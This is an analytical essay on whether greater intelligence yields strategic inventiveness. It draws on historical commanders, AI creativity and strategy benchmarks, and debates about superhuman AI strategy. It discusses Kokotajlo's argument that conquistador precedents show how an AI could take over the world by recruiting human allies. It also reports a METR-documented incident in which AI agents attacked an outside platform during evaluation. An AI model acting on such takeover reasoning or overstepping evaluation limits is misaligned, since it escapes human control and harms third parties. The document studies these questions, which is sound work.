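Hereditary monarchs are useful here because they came to power whether they were clever or dull. In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, Simonton (2018) reviews his studies of 342 European monarchs. Their rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with rated leadership, 0.32 with fame, and 0.13 with the number of notable events in their reigns.

The 0.67 is probably much too high, because the raters knew whom they were rating and a king who won his wars tends to look clever in retrospect. Fame is also a poor measure of success. The number of significant events in a reign accounted for about two thirds of the differences in fame, but bad events added about as much as good ones, and events outside the monarch's control counted about as much as those the monarch directed.

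Simonton's team removed names and other identifying details from biographical descriptions of US presidents, and separate raters then scored each description against a list of adjectives. One cluster of adjectives, which Simonton calls Intellectual Brilliance, correlated at 0.56 with experts' ratings of presidential performance, compared with only 0.31 to 0.34 for IQ. The cluster depends more on "wide interests", "artistic" and "inventive" than on "intelligent", so the result seems to point to inventiveness more than to plain intelligence.

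The comparison is less informative than it looks. Cox had estimated IQs for only eight presidents, and Simonton estimated the other 34 statistically from their scores for brilliance and openness to experience. Most of the IQs are therefore imprecise versions of the measures they are compared with. Removing the presidents' names doesn't eliminate hindsight bias either, because a biographer who already admires a president is more likely to call him inventive.

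The performance ratings must partly measure how memorable a presidency was, because assassination helps predict them but doesn't improve a president's strategy. In one survey, Simonton can predict 82% of the differences between presidents from six variables: Intellectual Brilliance, years in office, years of war, scandals, whether the president was a war hero, and whether he was assassinated. Without Intellectual Brilliance, the other five still predict 77%.

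Simonton cites a meta-analysis of 151 samples that found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correction for range restriction. This correlation is a better guide than the figures for kings and presidents, but it covers leadership of every kind and doesn't measure inventiveness.

### Generals and battles

Battles have winners and losers, so their results avoid some of the problems with using fame to measure success. In 1980, Simonton tried to predict the winners of 326 land battles from facts about the generals and their armies. He was right 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The useful predictors were the general's years of experience, current winning streak and willingness to attack, and whether either army had a divided command. Army size did not help to predict the winner, but it did help to predict which side suffered fewer casualties.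 Casualties were harder to predict, and the best combination of variables explained 18% of the variation across 205 battles.

Personal factors therefore mattered more to victory than circumstances did. It is harder to say which ones, because Simonton had no measure of the generals' intelligence or of whether the winner had done anything new. A winning streak may reflect skill, but also a good army or weak enemies.

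In *On Supreme Command*, Cavanaugh (2018) studied fewer people more closely. He used dispatches and memoranda to compare the decisions of Washington, Grant and Dwight Eisenhower with those of the commanders they defeated, and concluded that superior judgment mattered most, along with empathy and grit. Comparing winners with their opponents is better than studying winners alone. But Cavanaugh chose three winners and knew the results when he assessed their judgment, so some of the decisions may look wise only because they worked.

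Washington and Grant, two of his three exemplary commanders, have the two lowest final IQ estimates among Cox's eight presidents. Either good military judgment requires less of the ability that Cox was estimating, or that ability did not appear in the records of their youth. Cox's estimates stop at age 26, and Grant had done very little by then that would have impressed anybody.

### Choosing cases

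Gabel and Willbanks (2012), in *Great Commanders*, note that most generals who win battles are never called great. That label generally goes to those who achieve something unexpected or unprecedented, and Themistocles, Archimedes, Hernán Cortés and Napoleon all have that reputation. Because they were selected for their success, their careers can't show how often inventive strategies succeed, or whether success rises with intelligence. These four cases can still show where a winning idea came from and what it needed to work. They can also disprove sweeping claims, such as that only a greater genius can defeat a genius.

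### Themistocles and the silver

In about 483 BC, Athens received a large sum from silver newly discovered in its mines at Laurion. The Greek historian Herodotus writes that the Athenians planned to give each man ten drachmas from it. Themistocles, a politician, persuaded the assembly to spend the money on 200 warships instead (another ancient account gives 100).

Three years later King Xerxes of Persia invaded Greece with an army that the Athenians could not hope to stop. They abandoned Athens, moved their families to safety and manned the ships. The Persians burned the city, but this did not defeat the Athenians, whose main strength was now their navy. They supplied nearly half of the roughly 380 Greek ships that gathered at the nearby island of Salamis. When the other Greeks wanted to leave, Themistocles sent a messenger to tell the Persians that the Greeks were about to escape. The Persian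 fleet entered the narrow strait to trap them, but its greater numbers hindered it there, and it lost.

Themistocles made sea power decide the war. The huge invading army was far from home and depended on control of the sea, so Athens could make the invasion fail even though it could not win on land. The best ancient testimony about his mind comes from the historian Thucydides, who credits him with a natural intelligence that owed nothing to study and an unusual gift for judging quickly what to do in a crisis. Thucydides was writing decades after the victory and may have inferred these qualities from it. But Themistocles showed strategic inventiveness more than once. After the war, when the Spartans objected to Athens rebuilding its walls, he went to Sparta and kept them talking until the walls were high enough to defend.

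Themistocles also needed the silver, which turned up just in time, and a constitution that let one persuasive speaker redirect it. Storms had wrecked many Persian ships before Salamis. He may not have built the fleet to fight Persia. Herodotus says he recommended it for a war against Aegina, a neighbouring island. Plutarch, writing some 500 years later, took this as a clever way to win over voters who thought Persia was too far away to worry about. If Themistocles meant what he said, it was partly by accident that Athens had the right fleet to fight Persia.

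The fleet did not finish the war either. Xerxes went home but left an army behind, and a Greek force under Spartan command had to beat it on land the following year.

### Archimedes at Syracuse

The evidence for exceptional intellect is much stronger for Archimedes, because his surviving proofs show more about his ability than any childhood anecdote could. In 213 BC, when Archimedes was an old man, the Roman commander Marcellus attacked Syracuse, Archimedes' home city in Sicily, with an army and 60 large warships. Some of the ships were lashed together in pairs and carried ladders for climbing the sea wall.

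According to the Greek historian Polybius, Archimedes had prepared catapults for every distance. Ships that got too close for the heavy machines to hit came under fire from lighter ones, and those that reached the wall met archers shooting through openings at close range. Cranes swung out over the wall and dropped stones on the ladders. Other cranes lowered an iron claw that gripped a ship by the bow, lifted it until it stood on its stern, and let go. Attacks by land failed in much the same way. The famous story that he set ships on fire with mirrors isn't in Polybius, Livy or Plutarch, the main sources.

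Archimedes' innovation was to cover the whole approach to Syracuse with catapults, an existing weapon, so that courage and numbers no longer helped the attackers. He could do this because Hiero, the city's king for over 50 years, had paid for the machines in peacetime, and because Syracuse already had massive walls. An equally brilliant engineer in a poor town could have designed such defenses but not built them.

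Marcellus then gave up on assault and surrounded the city. Polybius remarks that the Romans could have taken Syracuse at once if somebody had removed one old man, Archimedes. But his machines offered no protection against hunger, and the Romans had time. In 212 BC a Roman noticed a low stretch of wall and worked out its height by counting the layers of stone. Roman soldiers climbed it at night during a festival, when many of the guards were drunk. Disease destroyed most of a Carthaginian army that had come to help the city, and a mercenary officer let the Romans into the last districts. A soldier killed Archimedes during the looting.

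Marcellus was a much weaker engineer than Archimedes, but he only had to find one way into Syracuse that the machines did not cover, while Archimedes had to block every way in. Archimedes still delayed the city's fall by more than a year, and that delay might have saved it if the Carthaginian army had stayed healthy.

### Cortés and Narváez

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Within about two and a half years he controlled Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (Aztecs), who dominated much of central Mexico. His rival Pánfilo de Narváez allows a comparison that is rare in history, because he was also a Spanish commander and had the same weapons and more men.

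The governor of Cuba had sent Cortés to explore and trade, and then tried to replace him. Cortés founded a town on the coast, and its council, made up of his own followers, appointed him captain under the king's direct authority. This gave him a legal basis for claiming that he was not a mutineer. He then allied with peoples who resented the Mexica, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had fought him at first. In November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage.

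The governor sent Narváez with roughly a thousand men to arrest Cortés in the spring of 1520. Cortés left a garrison in the capital and marched to the coast with about 300. He sent agents ahead with gold for Narváez's officers and stories of how much more there was, then attacked at night in the rain. Narváez lost an eye and was defeated, and most of his army joined Cortés. Narváez had relied on superior force to make the arrest, while Cortés competed with him for the loyalty of the same soldiers.

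This is good evidence that numbers and weapons don't decide everything, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence, because Cortés had a head start. He had been in the country for a year and had gold to give away, local contacts and an interpreter, Malintzin, who spoke Mayan and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. At first she translated Nahuatl into Mayan for a shipwrecked Spaniard, who translated it into Spanish. Cortés had found both of them by luck, Malintzin among a group of enslaved women that a defeated town handed over. Nobody can say what Narváez would have done with a year's start and the same two interpreters. He later led an expedition to Florida, where four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland with him survived. That suggests he was a poor commander, so Cortés may not have needed to be brilliant to beat him.

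Cortés nearly lost everything soon afterwards. While he was away, his garrison in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city's residents rose against the Spaniards. The Spaniards lost hundreds of men, and even more of their allies, when they fled on the night of 30 June 1520. The survivors reached Tlaxcala, whose leaders debated whether to kill them but decided to keep the alliance. Smallpox, which had probably arrived with Narváez's ships, reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed a large part of the population, including Moctezuma's successor.

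In 1521 Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan, a city on an island in a lake, with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies. He also had 13 small warships, which workers had built in Tlaxcala and carried over the mountains in pieces. The ships cut off the city's food, and it surrendered after a siege of about 11 weeks. Spaniards probably made up no more than 1 or 2 percent of the besiegers.

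Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, that small groups of Europeans conquered large regions with technology and cunning only somewhat better than their opponents'. They did so despite knowing little about the places they invaded and fighting among themselves. An AI system with a similarly modest advantage might then be able to take over much of the world without starting from a position of great power.

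Historians of the conquest had already raised objections that apply to this argument. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men brought about the conquest, and points to the Spaniards' allies, epidemics and divisions among local states. He also shows that seizing a ruler, finding interpreters and recruiting the ruler's local enemies were routine Spanish methods from earlier conquests in the Caribbean. Much of the evidence for Cortés's personal brilliance comes from his own letters to the king, in which he had to justify his mutiny.

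The war can also be read from the Tlaxcalan side. The Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Mexica for generations, and in 1519 they found foreigners with steel, guns and horses whom they could use against them. On this reading, it was the Tlaxcalans who changed how the old war was fought. They might have seen Cortés as a resource, though they misjudged what would happen afterwards.

These objections don't fully answer Kokotajlo. An AI system could also recruit human allies who each expected to gain, and start with methods its opponents had never seen. His third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, took major ports around the Indian Ocean without an epidemic to help him. The objections are stronger against the idea that superior intelligence explains the conquests. The Mexica were surprised mainly because the Spaniards came from a world with different animals, weapons, diseases and habits of war, and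 none of these required Cortés to be cleverer than Moctezuma. The precedent also depends on luck that a planner couldn't count on, since Cortés would probably be as little known as Narváez if the leaders of Tlaxcala had voted against him in July 1520.

### Napoleon and his teachers

Napoleon's best-known ideas predated his career. In the 1770s Jacques de Guibert called for armies of citizens that would march fast in separate columns and live off the land instead of waiting for supply wagons. Pierre de Bourcet, a specialist in mountain warfare, planned campaigns in which columns spread out to threaten several places at once, then came together before the enemy could do the same. Napoleon trained as an artillery officer in an army where such ideas were circulating.

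Napoleon combined them on a scale nobody had managed before. In 1805 he moved about 200,000 men from the Channel coast and elsewhere to the Danube, mostly in separate corps. Each corps was a small army with its own infantry, cavalry and guns, strong enough to hold out for perhaps a day until its neighbours arrived. The Austrian general Mack, waiting at Ulm for an attack from the west, found the French behind him and surrendered with more than 20,000 men after little fighting. While earlier commanders had often fought for fortresses and provinces, Napoleon targeted the enemy's army and tried to put it in a losing position before the battle started.

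Napoleon was clearly able. He passed the artillery examination after one year of preparation, when most candidates took longer, though he came 42nd out of 58. Cox's highest estimate of his IQ was 145, below the average of 151 among the gifted children Terman was studying in California. Many of his contemporaries were probably as intelligent as he was.

Very few others had Napoleon's opportunities. The Revolution had driven out most of the noble officers who would have outranked him, and he rose from captain to general within a few months in 1793, at the age of 24. The Revolution had also given France mass conscription. After 1799 he ruled the country, so he could act on a plan without first persuading a king or minister. Gabel and Willbanks describe him as harnessing forces that the Revolution had released, and observe that reaching high command is as much a political process as a military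 one. In a small statistical study of Napoleon and his contemporaries, Simonton found that the individual commander and the circumstances of the time each explained a significant part of military success.

By 1813 Napoleon's enemies had studied him for years. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden agreed on the Trachenberg Plan, under which any army that Napoleon attacked in person would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. Jean Bernadotte, who helped to draw it up, had been one of those marshals before he became crown prince of Sweden. Within about two weeks in August and September, the allies beat four French forces under Oudinot, Macdonald, Vandamme and Ney. Napoleon won at Dresden, where the main allied army fought him instead of retreating. In October the allies brought their armies together at Leipzig, heavily outnumbered him, and won.

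A committee of less gifted men produced the plan, and they did it by reframing the problem. They accepted that Napoleon was the better general and made this matter less, since he could only be in one place. Other things had changed too, as Napoleon had lost most of an experienced army in Russia the year before and turned 44 during the campaign. Simonton found that, among 25 long-reigning European monarchs, success in foreign wars tended to fall with age, and some measures of success peaked at about 42.

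### How quickly opponents learned

| Innovator | New move | How opponents adapted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themistocles | Decided a land invasion at sea | The Persians beached their ships at Mycale and fought from behind a stockade | About a year |
| Archimedes | Covered every approach to the city with machines | Marcellus stopped attacking and began a blockade | Soon after the first assaults failed |
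| Cortés | Combined local allies with warships on the lake | The Mexica set stakes under water to trap the ships and dodged sideways when cannon fired | Weeks |
| Napoleon | Moved separate corps that joined up for battle | The allies avoided him and attacked his marshals | Eight years after Ulm |

The Mexica adapted quickly and once captured dozens of Spaniards in a single day, but they were defeated because they were starving and smallpox had already killed many of their potential fighters. The Persians also drew a sensible conclusion from Salamis but still lost at Mycale. An inventor can therefore keep winning after the surprise has gone if the first success weakened the opponent enough, or if other advantages have built up in the meantime.

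Napoleon's opponents took longest to counter him, although his methods were hardly secret. Several had to reorganise their armies before they could use similar methods, and no state could carry out the plan of 1813 alone. Austria, without allies in the field, beat him at Aspern-Essling in 1809 but lost the war six weeks later. Getting rival governments to act together delayed his opponents more than working out what he was doing.

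Marcellus had the easiest task, because every Roman commander already knew how to run a blockade. He needed only to notice that assault had stopped working and to have enough men, ships and food to wait. Even a brilliant invention may only delay an opponent with such reserves and use up some of them.

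## Whether more capable AI models are more inventive

Researchers can give dozens of AI models the same problem, whereas nobody can put a hundred people of different intelligence in Napoleon's position and see who wins. The models range from some that can barely follow instructions to some that prove famous theorems, and they have no family money, home town or office to affect the results. Researchers can also repeat a problem many times to average out luck, or let a model reason at length on one attempt and not on the next.

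Many AI models come from the same few companies and learned from much the same text, so 80 models provide less evidence than 80 unrelated people would. Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so a correlation across models may exaggerate the link between two abilities. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary would correlate with running speed because older children do better at both.

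### Creativity across 83 models

*AGC-Bench*, by Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), reports the broadest comparison. They found 497 published tests of AI creativity and ran 67 text-based ones on 83 models released between 2024 and 2026. The tests cover brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour.

Each test kept its original scoring method. In 24 tests, other AI models judge the answers, so the researchers used three judges and adjusted the scores for how lenient each was. A model's overall score is the average, across the tests, of how far it scored above or below the other models. Models that did well in one area usually did well in the rest, and a single factor, much like g, accounted for 81.5% of the differences across the six areas.

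The researchers measured fluid reasoning with letter puzzles, in which one string of letters changes and the model has to change another string in the same way. The puzzles use shuffled alphabets, so a model can't rely on memorised examples. They measured general knowledge with a standard exam. They also looked at model size, which is usually given as the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters, called active parameters, for each word.

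| Measure | Models | Rank correlation with creativity | Chance that the higher of two models on this measure is also the more creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 82 | 0.55 | 69% |
| General knowledge | 57 | 0.62 | 72% |
| Total parameters | 42 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Active parameters | 42 | 0.37 | 63% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes bell curves. For people, the average correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking would convert to 58%. A fairer comparison is with the human latent-variable values of 0.40 and above, because averaging 67 tests removes most of the noise. The figure for fluid reasoning is only a little higher than those, and the mix of old and new models may explain the difference.

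Beaty and colleagues also tried to change how creative models were. On a smaller set of tasks, telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" had an effect of 1.40 standard deviations, while letting ten models reason before answering had an effect of 0.34. The researchers take this as a sign that the tasks measure creativity and not just reasoning. However, they scored these answers for novelty and diversity, which an instruction to be creative is bound to raise. The most creative of the 201 people in their sample still scored higher than the most creative model.

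### How the definition changes the answer

Other studies have found that more capable models are no more creative, or even less so. Findings differ largely because studies define creativity differently. Suppose a shop owner in a price war asks an old AI model for advice ten times and gets ten different ideas, eight of which would bankrupt her. A new model recommends subscriptions all ten times. The old model is more creative if creativity means variety, but the new one is if it means usefulness. If her rival asks another company's new model and also gets subscriptions, a study that compares answers across companies' models would rate both new models as uncreative.

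In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) measured variety and usefulness separately. At each step of a problem, a model produced ten possible continuations, which the researchers grouped by meaning. Their variety score is the entropy of those groups, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them. With natural logarithms and equally likely continuations, the score is 0 if all ten mean the same thing, 0.69 if they form two groups of five, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A panel of AI judges then rated the finished solution.

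The table shows how five of the models performed on problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. The usefulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines feasibility, safety and effectiveness.

| Model | Variety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |

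Larger and newer models were much more useful, but their ideas were no more varied. Vicuna 7B, a small early model, tied for the most varied ideas but scored 0.00 for effectiveness. Variety scores were often so close to the maximum of 2.30 that a better model had little room to improve. But on a set of research problems where scores were sometimes well below the maximum, GPT-4o (2.07) still barely beat Llama 3.1 8B (2.04), so the limited room can't be the whole explanation. Most of the models in the study are now old.

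He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, averaged usefulness, originality and surprise into a single score out of 100. Four versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, scored 31.9, 35.0, 35.4 and 35.3. The scoring method produces part of this apparent plateau. For questions with a right answer, the researchers define surprise as a model's lack of confidence in its own correct answers, so a model loses points as it becomes more confident in them. Between the smallest and largest versions, accuracy on quiz questions rose from 53% to 76%, while surprise fell from 19.5 to 6.7. However, size didn't help with storytelling either, where an AI judge scored all three qualities.

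Reasoning helped much more than size in this study. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 54.3, compared with 35.4 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The two models also differ in training, but a smaller model scored higher on every measure with reasoning switched on. Beaty and colleagues found a weaker effect of reasoning on tasks that they scored without rating usefulness.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found that responses from different companies' models had become more similar, especially on the Alternate Uses Task. They gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 this task and 100 open-ended requests from real users. They then converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between responses from different companies' models. On the Alternate Uses Task, the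 average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their data don't show that any single model is. Models may resemble each other more because they are better, just as ten chess players who all find the best move resemble each other more than ten beginners do. The similarity could still matter in a contest, where a move has to be one that the opponent hasn't considered. If both sides ask similar models for advice, each may easily foresee what the other's model will suggest, so better models could give better advice and still produce fewer surprises.

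Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) review 82 papers in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* and describe a similar conflict. Studies that compare a model's answers with text on the web report that larger models are more novel, while studies that compare the answers with each other report a decline in diversity. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the quality of unusual answers, meaning those with many four-word sequences that never appear in the Pile, a huge collection of text.

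Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts of a creative-writing test into five groups, from ordinary to rare, ranked up to 26 models within each group, and compared these rankings with one based on votes by human readers. For the three more ordinary groups, the rankings agreed with the human one on the order of two models only 53% to 58% of the time, barely better than chance. For the two rarest groups, they agreed 67% to 70% of the time. A difficult science exam produced a similar pattern. Rare prompts therefore seem to better identify the models that people prefer for creative writing. But the human ranking closely follows the models' overall ranking, and Wang and colleagues say they can't separate creativity from general capability.

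In one test of ways to make models more creative, doubling the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words raised novelty by 37% but reduced quality on the rarest material by 55%. Keeping a model's answers good is much harder than making them more unusual. A strategic invention has to work, so tests that count usefulness are a closer measure of it than tests of variety alone, and usefulness mostly rises with capability.

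### AI models as business strategists

These studies all concern creativity, and none includes an opponent. There is less evidence on strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, says AI rivals experienced professionals at generating plausible strategic options. A plausible option may still fail, so better evidence comes from studies that score the results of decisions.

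Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models play a business-school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for up to eight years. An established product brings in about 80% of revenue at first, and a new technology the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Sales of the old product drop around the fourth year. Sales of the new technology can grow very fast, but only after several years of investment, so the best results usually come from keeping the old business profitable while investing early in the new one.

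The researchers renamed the company and its products so that models could not reproduce a memorized solution. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students, who had an advantage because their course covered this kind of dilemma.

Scores rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, and several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the students' average. Scores then fell, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, from the second half of 2025, did worse than both the earlier models and the students. Up to a point, models that scored better on a science exam also did better in the simulation, but among the latest models, higher exam scores went with worse results. The newer models made high profits from the old product and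 neglected the new one. GPT-5, for example, recommended pausing all research on the new technology.

This is the clearest case in which more capable models did worse at strategy, but it may partly reflect the scoring. Nobody told the models whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth, and a player who aimed only for profit would do badly because profit makes up one third of the score. Allen and McDonald checked this by telling the models to focus on the new technology. The newest models improved slightly but still scored lower than the best earlier models had without the instruction. Those earlier models now overinvested and were fired in the simulation for their losses. With the instruction, newer models tended to score higher than older ones, but the average score was lower than without it. The decline seems to reflect how models interpret a vague goal as much as how well they can pursue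 a clear one. It may not extend to models from late 2026, which the study does not include.

The simulation measures strategy, but it leaves very little room for reframing. Each year a model submits 14 numbers and an explanation. It can't license the new technology to a competitor, sell the old business or persuade a customer to pay for the research. The competitors are part of the program. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises recent strategy tests as showing that leading models write coherent plans but struggle to adapt, respond to competitors and position a company differently from its rivals. The last of these is closest to strategic inventiveness.

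Choosing among ideas may be easier for models than finding a distinctive one. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that simulations, whose payoffs are known, don't test foresight about uncertain events. It asked models to predict how real ventures would turn out, and the leading models beat experienced managers and investors with MBA training. Strategists need this skill to choose among ideas, but it is different from coming up with them.

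### The argument that models only recombine

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues that language models can't produce a strategic or scientific breakthrough, however well they do on ordinary tasks. Models learn to predict text, so they tend to produce ideas that appear often in their training data. This makes them good at summarising what people know and at combining familiar ideas. McBride, following the philosopher Margaret Boden, distinguishes this combining from transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

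McBride's main business example is the first iPhone. In 2006, phone makers generally agreed that a good phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a plastic screen, simple software and, if it was expensive, a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five at once. McBride argues that a model trained on the text of 2006 would have suggested a slightly better BlackBerry, because each of Apple's choices was rare in that text and the combination never appeared. A model trained on the physics of 1905 would likewise have kept the absolute time that Einstein gave up.

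McBride argues that telling a model to reject the consensus doesn't solve the problem, because the user would have to know which beliefs to reject and in what way, which is the hard part. This is a good argument about a single answer to a single question, but it is weaker for a system that can make many attempts and check them. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding the right idea on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 5,000 attempts. Something must still be able to recognise the idea when it appears.

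### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides a way to recognise it, because a computer can check every step of a proof. McBride also applies the argument to mathematics, and attributes much of the models' success there to recombining patterns instead of constructing new arguments. This claim was severely tested in the months after the article came out in March 2026.

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. He found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which was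 more than from 1992 to 2025.

According to djbinder, counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general claim) made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against one defense of the recombination argument, which is that AI mostly finds counterexamples, and a machine might find those by searching through a great many cases without any new idea.

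Some of the results also contradicted what experts believed, which McBride considers especially hard for a language model to do. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The improvement in speed is tiny, but the standard assumptions ruled out any improvement of this kind. The proof shows that models can do more than repeat the most common view.

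Many of the proofs may recombine known techniques, as a defender of McBride could argue, but so do most human proofs and Napoleon's campaigns. If recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis or trap an Austrian army at Ulm, being limited to it is not much of a handicap.

The stronger defence is that solving a famous problem doesn't transform a field. People had posed these problems, often decades earlier, and everyone agreed on what would count as a solution. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that this is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The solved problems show that AI can restructure a problem somebody has set, at a level that very few people, if any, can match, but they don't show whether it can invent a new branch of mathematics or decide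 that mathematicians have been asking the wrong question.

The sudden increase doesn't necessarily mean that inventiveness accelerates as capability rises. As with patents, a steady rise in ability can produce many successes at once when it passes the level the problems require. Companies may also have spent more computing time on each problem. People helped too. Alpöge, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a plateau in mathematical invention at or below the level of the best human mathematicians.

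### From proofs to strategy

The mathematical results concern creativity in problem solving, not strategy. A failed attempt in business or war loses money or lives and alerts opponents, while a failed proof uses only computing time. Nobody can check a strategy in advance, either. In 2006, no program could have confirmed that millions of people would be happy to type on glass. McBride's argument is therefore stronger for strategy than for mathematics, because a model that produces one excellent plan among 5,000 may be unable to identify it.

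More capable models probably gain the most in contests where they can check a plan before using it, though no study covered here has compared these contests with others. A model could check a plan fairly well in a computer game, a legal dispute with clear precedents or a cyberattack that it can rehearse on a copy of the target system. It would have much more trouble checking a plan for a new consumer product or an alliance between rival governments.

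Researchers also lack a good measure of reframing in AI models. Beaty and colleagues say creativity that reshapes the space of possible ideas is still hard to assess, and McBride knows of no benchmark for truly novel strategy. According to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR, AI agents attacked an outside platform while being evaluated in July 2026. They changed the contest without anyone prompting them to, but a single incident can't show whether more capable models do this more often.

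The experiment described earlier, in which players can propose moves that the rules neither mention nor forbid, would be easier to run on AI models than on people. Researchers could take dozens of models of known ability and have each play hundreds of different games in a confined simulated world, with no memory of previous games. They could also give every model the same budget, contacts and information, then vary these one at a time. That would show how much a more capable model gains from having more of each, and whether a less capable model can do as well if it is given more.

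## Whether human evidence extends to minds beyond the human range

The patent records stop at about the 1 in 10,000 level of ability, and the Swedish military scores don't distinguish between IQs above about 126. Predicting how a far more intelligent mind would do in a contest therefore requires extrapolating from the human evidence or arguing from something else, and people who have tried disagree sharply.

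Part of the disagreement comes from merging three questions. The first is whether a better strategy exists. In noughts and crosses it doesn't, because a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. The second is whether more intelligence would find it. Every coffee shop in the price war could have offered subscriptions, but somebody had to think of them. The third is whether the finder could carry the strategy out, which takes money, trust and permission. An AI could outmanoeuvre people only if the answer to all three is yes.

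### The argument from chaos

Computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022) that superior intelligence would give an AI no decisive edge in strategy. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will one day far exceed people in many fields, and that some systems might pursue goals over years.

One argument is that people would have AI tools too, so the relevant contest is between, say, a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a company run entirely by AI. Both would have excellent software and product designs, because people can test such work before they use it. But nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until somebody has carried it out. The AI-run company would therefore have to win through better long-term strategy.

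Barak and Edelman think extra skill adds little to long-range prediction. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for tomorrow, but by less for next week. For a particular day next year, neither does better than the seasonal average, and a cleverer forecaster couldn't either. Barak and Edelman expect the value of extra skill to shrink in the same way for economies and wars, which depend on many people who are hard to predict.

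They cite evidence that human leaders are not exceptionally intelligent. If processing information were the key to long-term strategy, they would expect the heads of companies and countries to come from the top 0.1% in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above average. In the Swedish military scores, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees were only about 0.85 standard deviations above average, below doctors and economists.

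They also expect AI to be hard to train for long-term strategy. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, it will rarely get a reward to learn from. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, it would complete ten steps 35% of the time and fifty steps 0.5% of the time.

Finally, Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive that recommends the business equivalent of sacrificing a queen in chess, a move that works only through an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. The board could not check the reasoning and would have to follow the plan on trust for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, and see almost no evidence that such plans work outside games. They claim only that an AI strategist would have a small advantage over a person with good tools, not that such a strategist is impossible.

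### What critics replied

The most obvious reply to the evidence about leaders was that companies choose chief executives for several traits at once, which lowers their average intelligence even if more intelligence always helps, as in the worked example of the most successful 1 in 10,000. In the online discussion after the essay, Edelman agreed that this evidence might be the essay's weakest point. He added that even if more intelligent chief executives performed better, AI tools might give an ordinary one the same improvement.

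Another answer, given in a note to the essay, is that companies pay chief executives so much that they would already hire more intelligent ones if it helped. But people with an IQ of 160 who are also outstanding at everything else the job requires are so rare that most boards will never meet one. An AI developer might not have to trade intelligence against those other abilities, because it could try to improve one without giving up the others.

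Critics also objected that the human range is narrow. People's brains are much alike in size and speed, and nobody has more than a few decades of experience. The essay estimates that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future AI will train on about a trillion. By those figures, the AI's training would equal about 500,000 years of a worker's reading and listening, though the essay says 5 million. Comparisons between people can't show what effect a gap that large would have.

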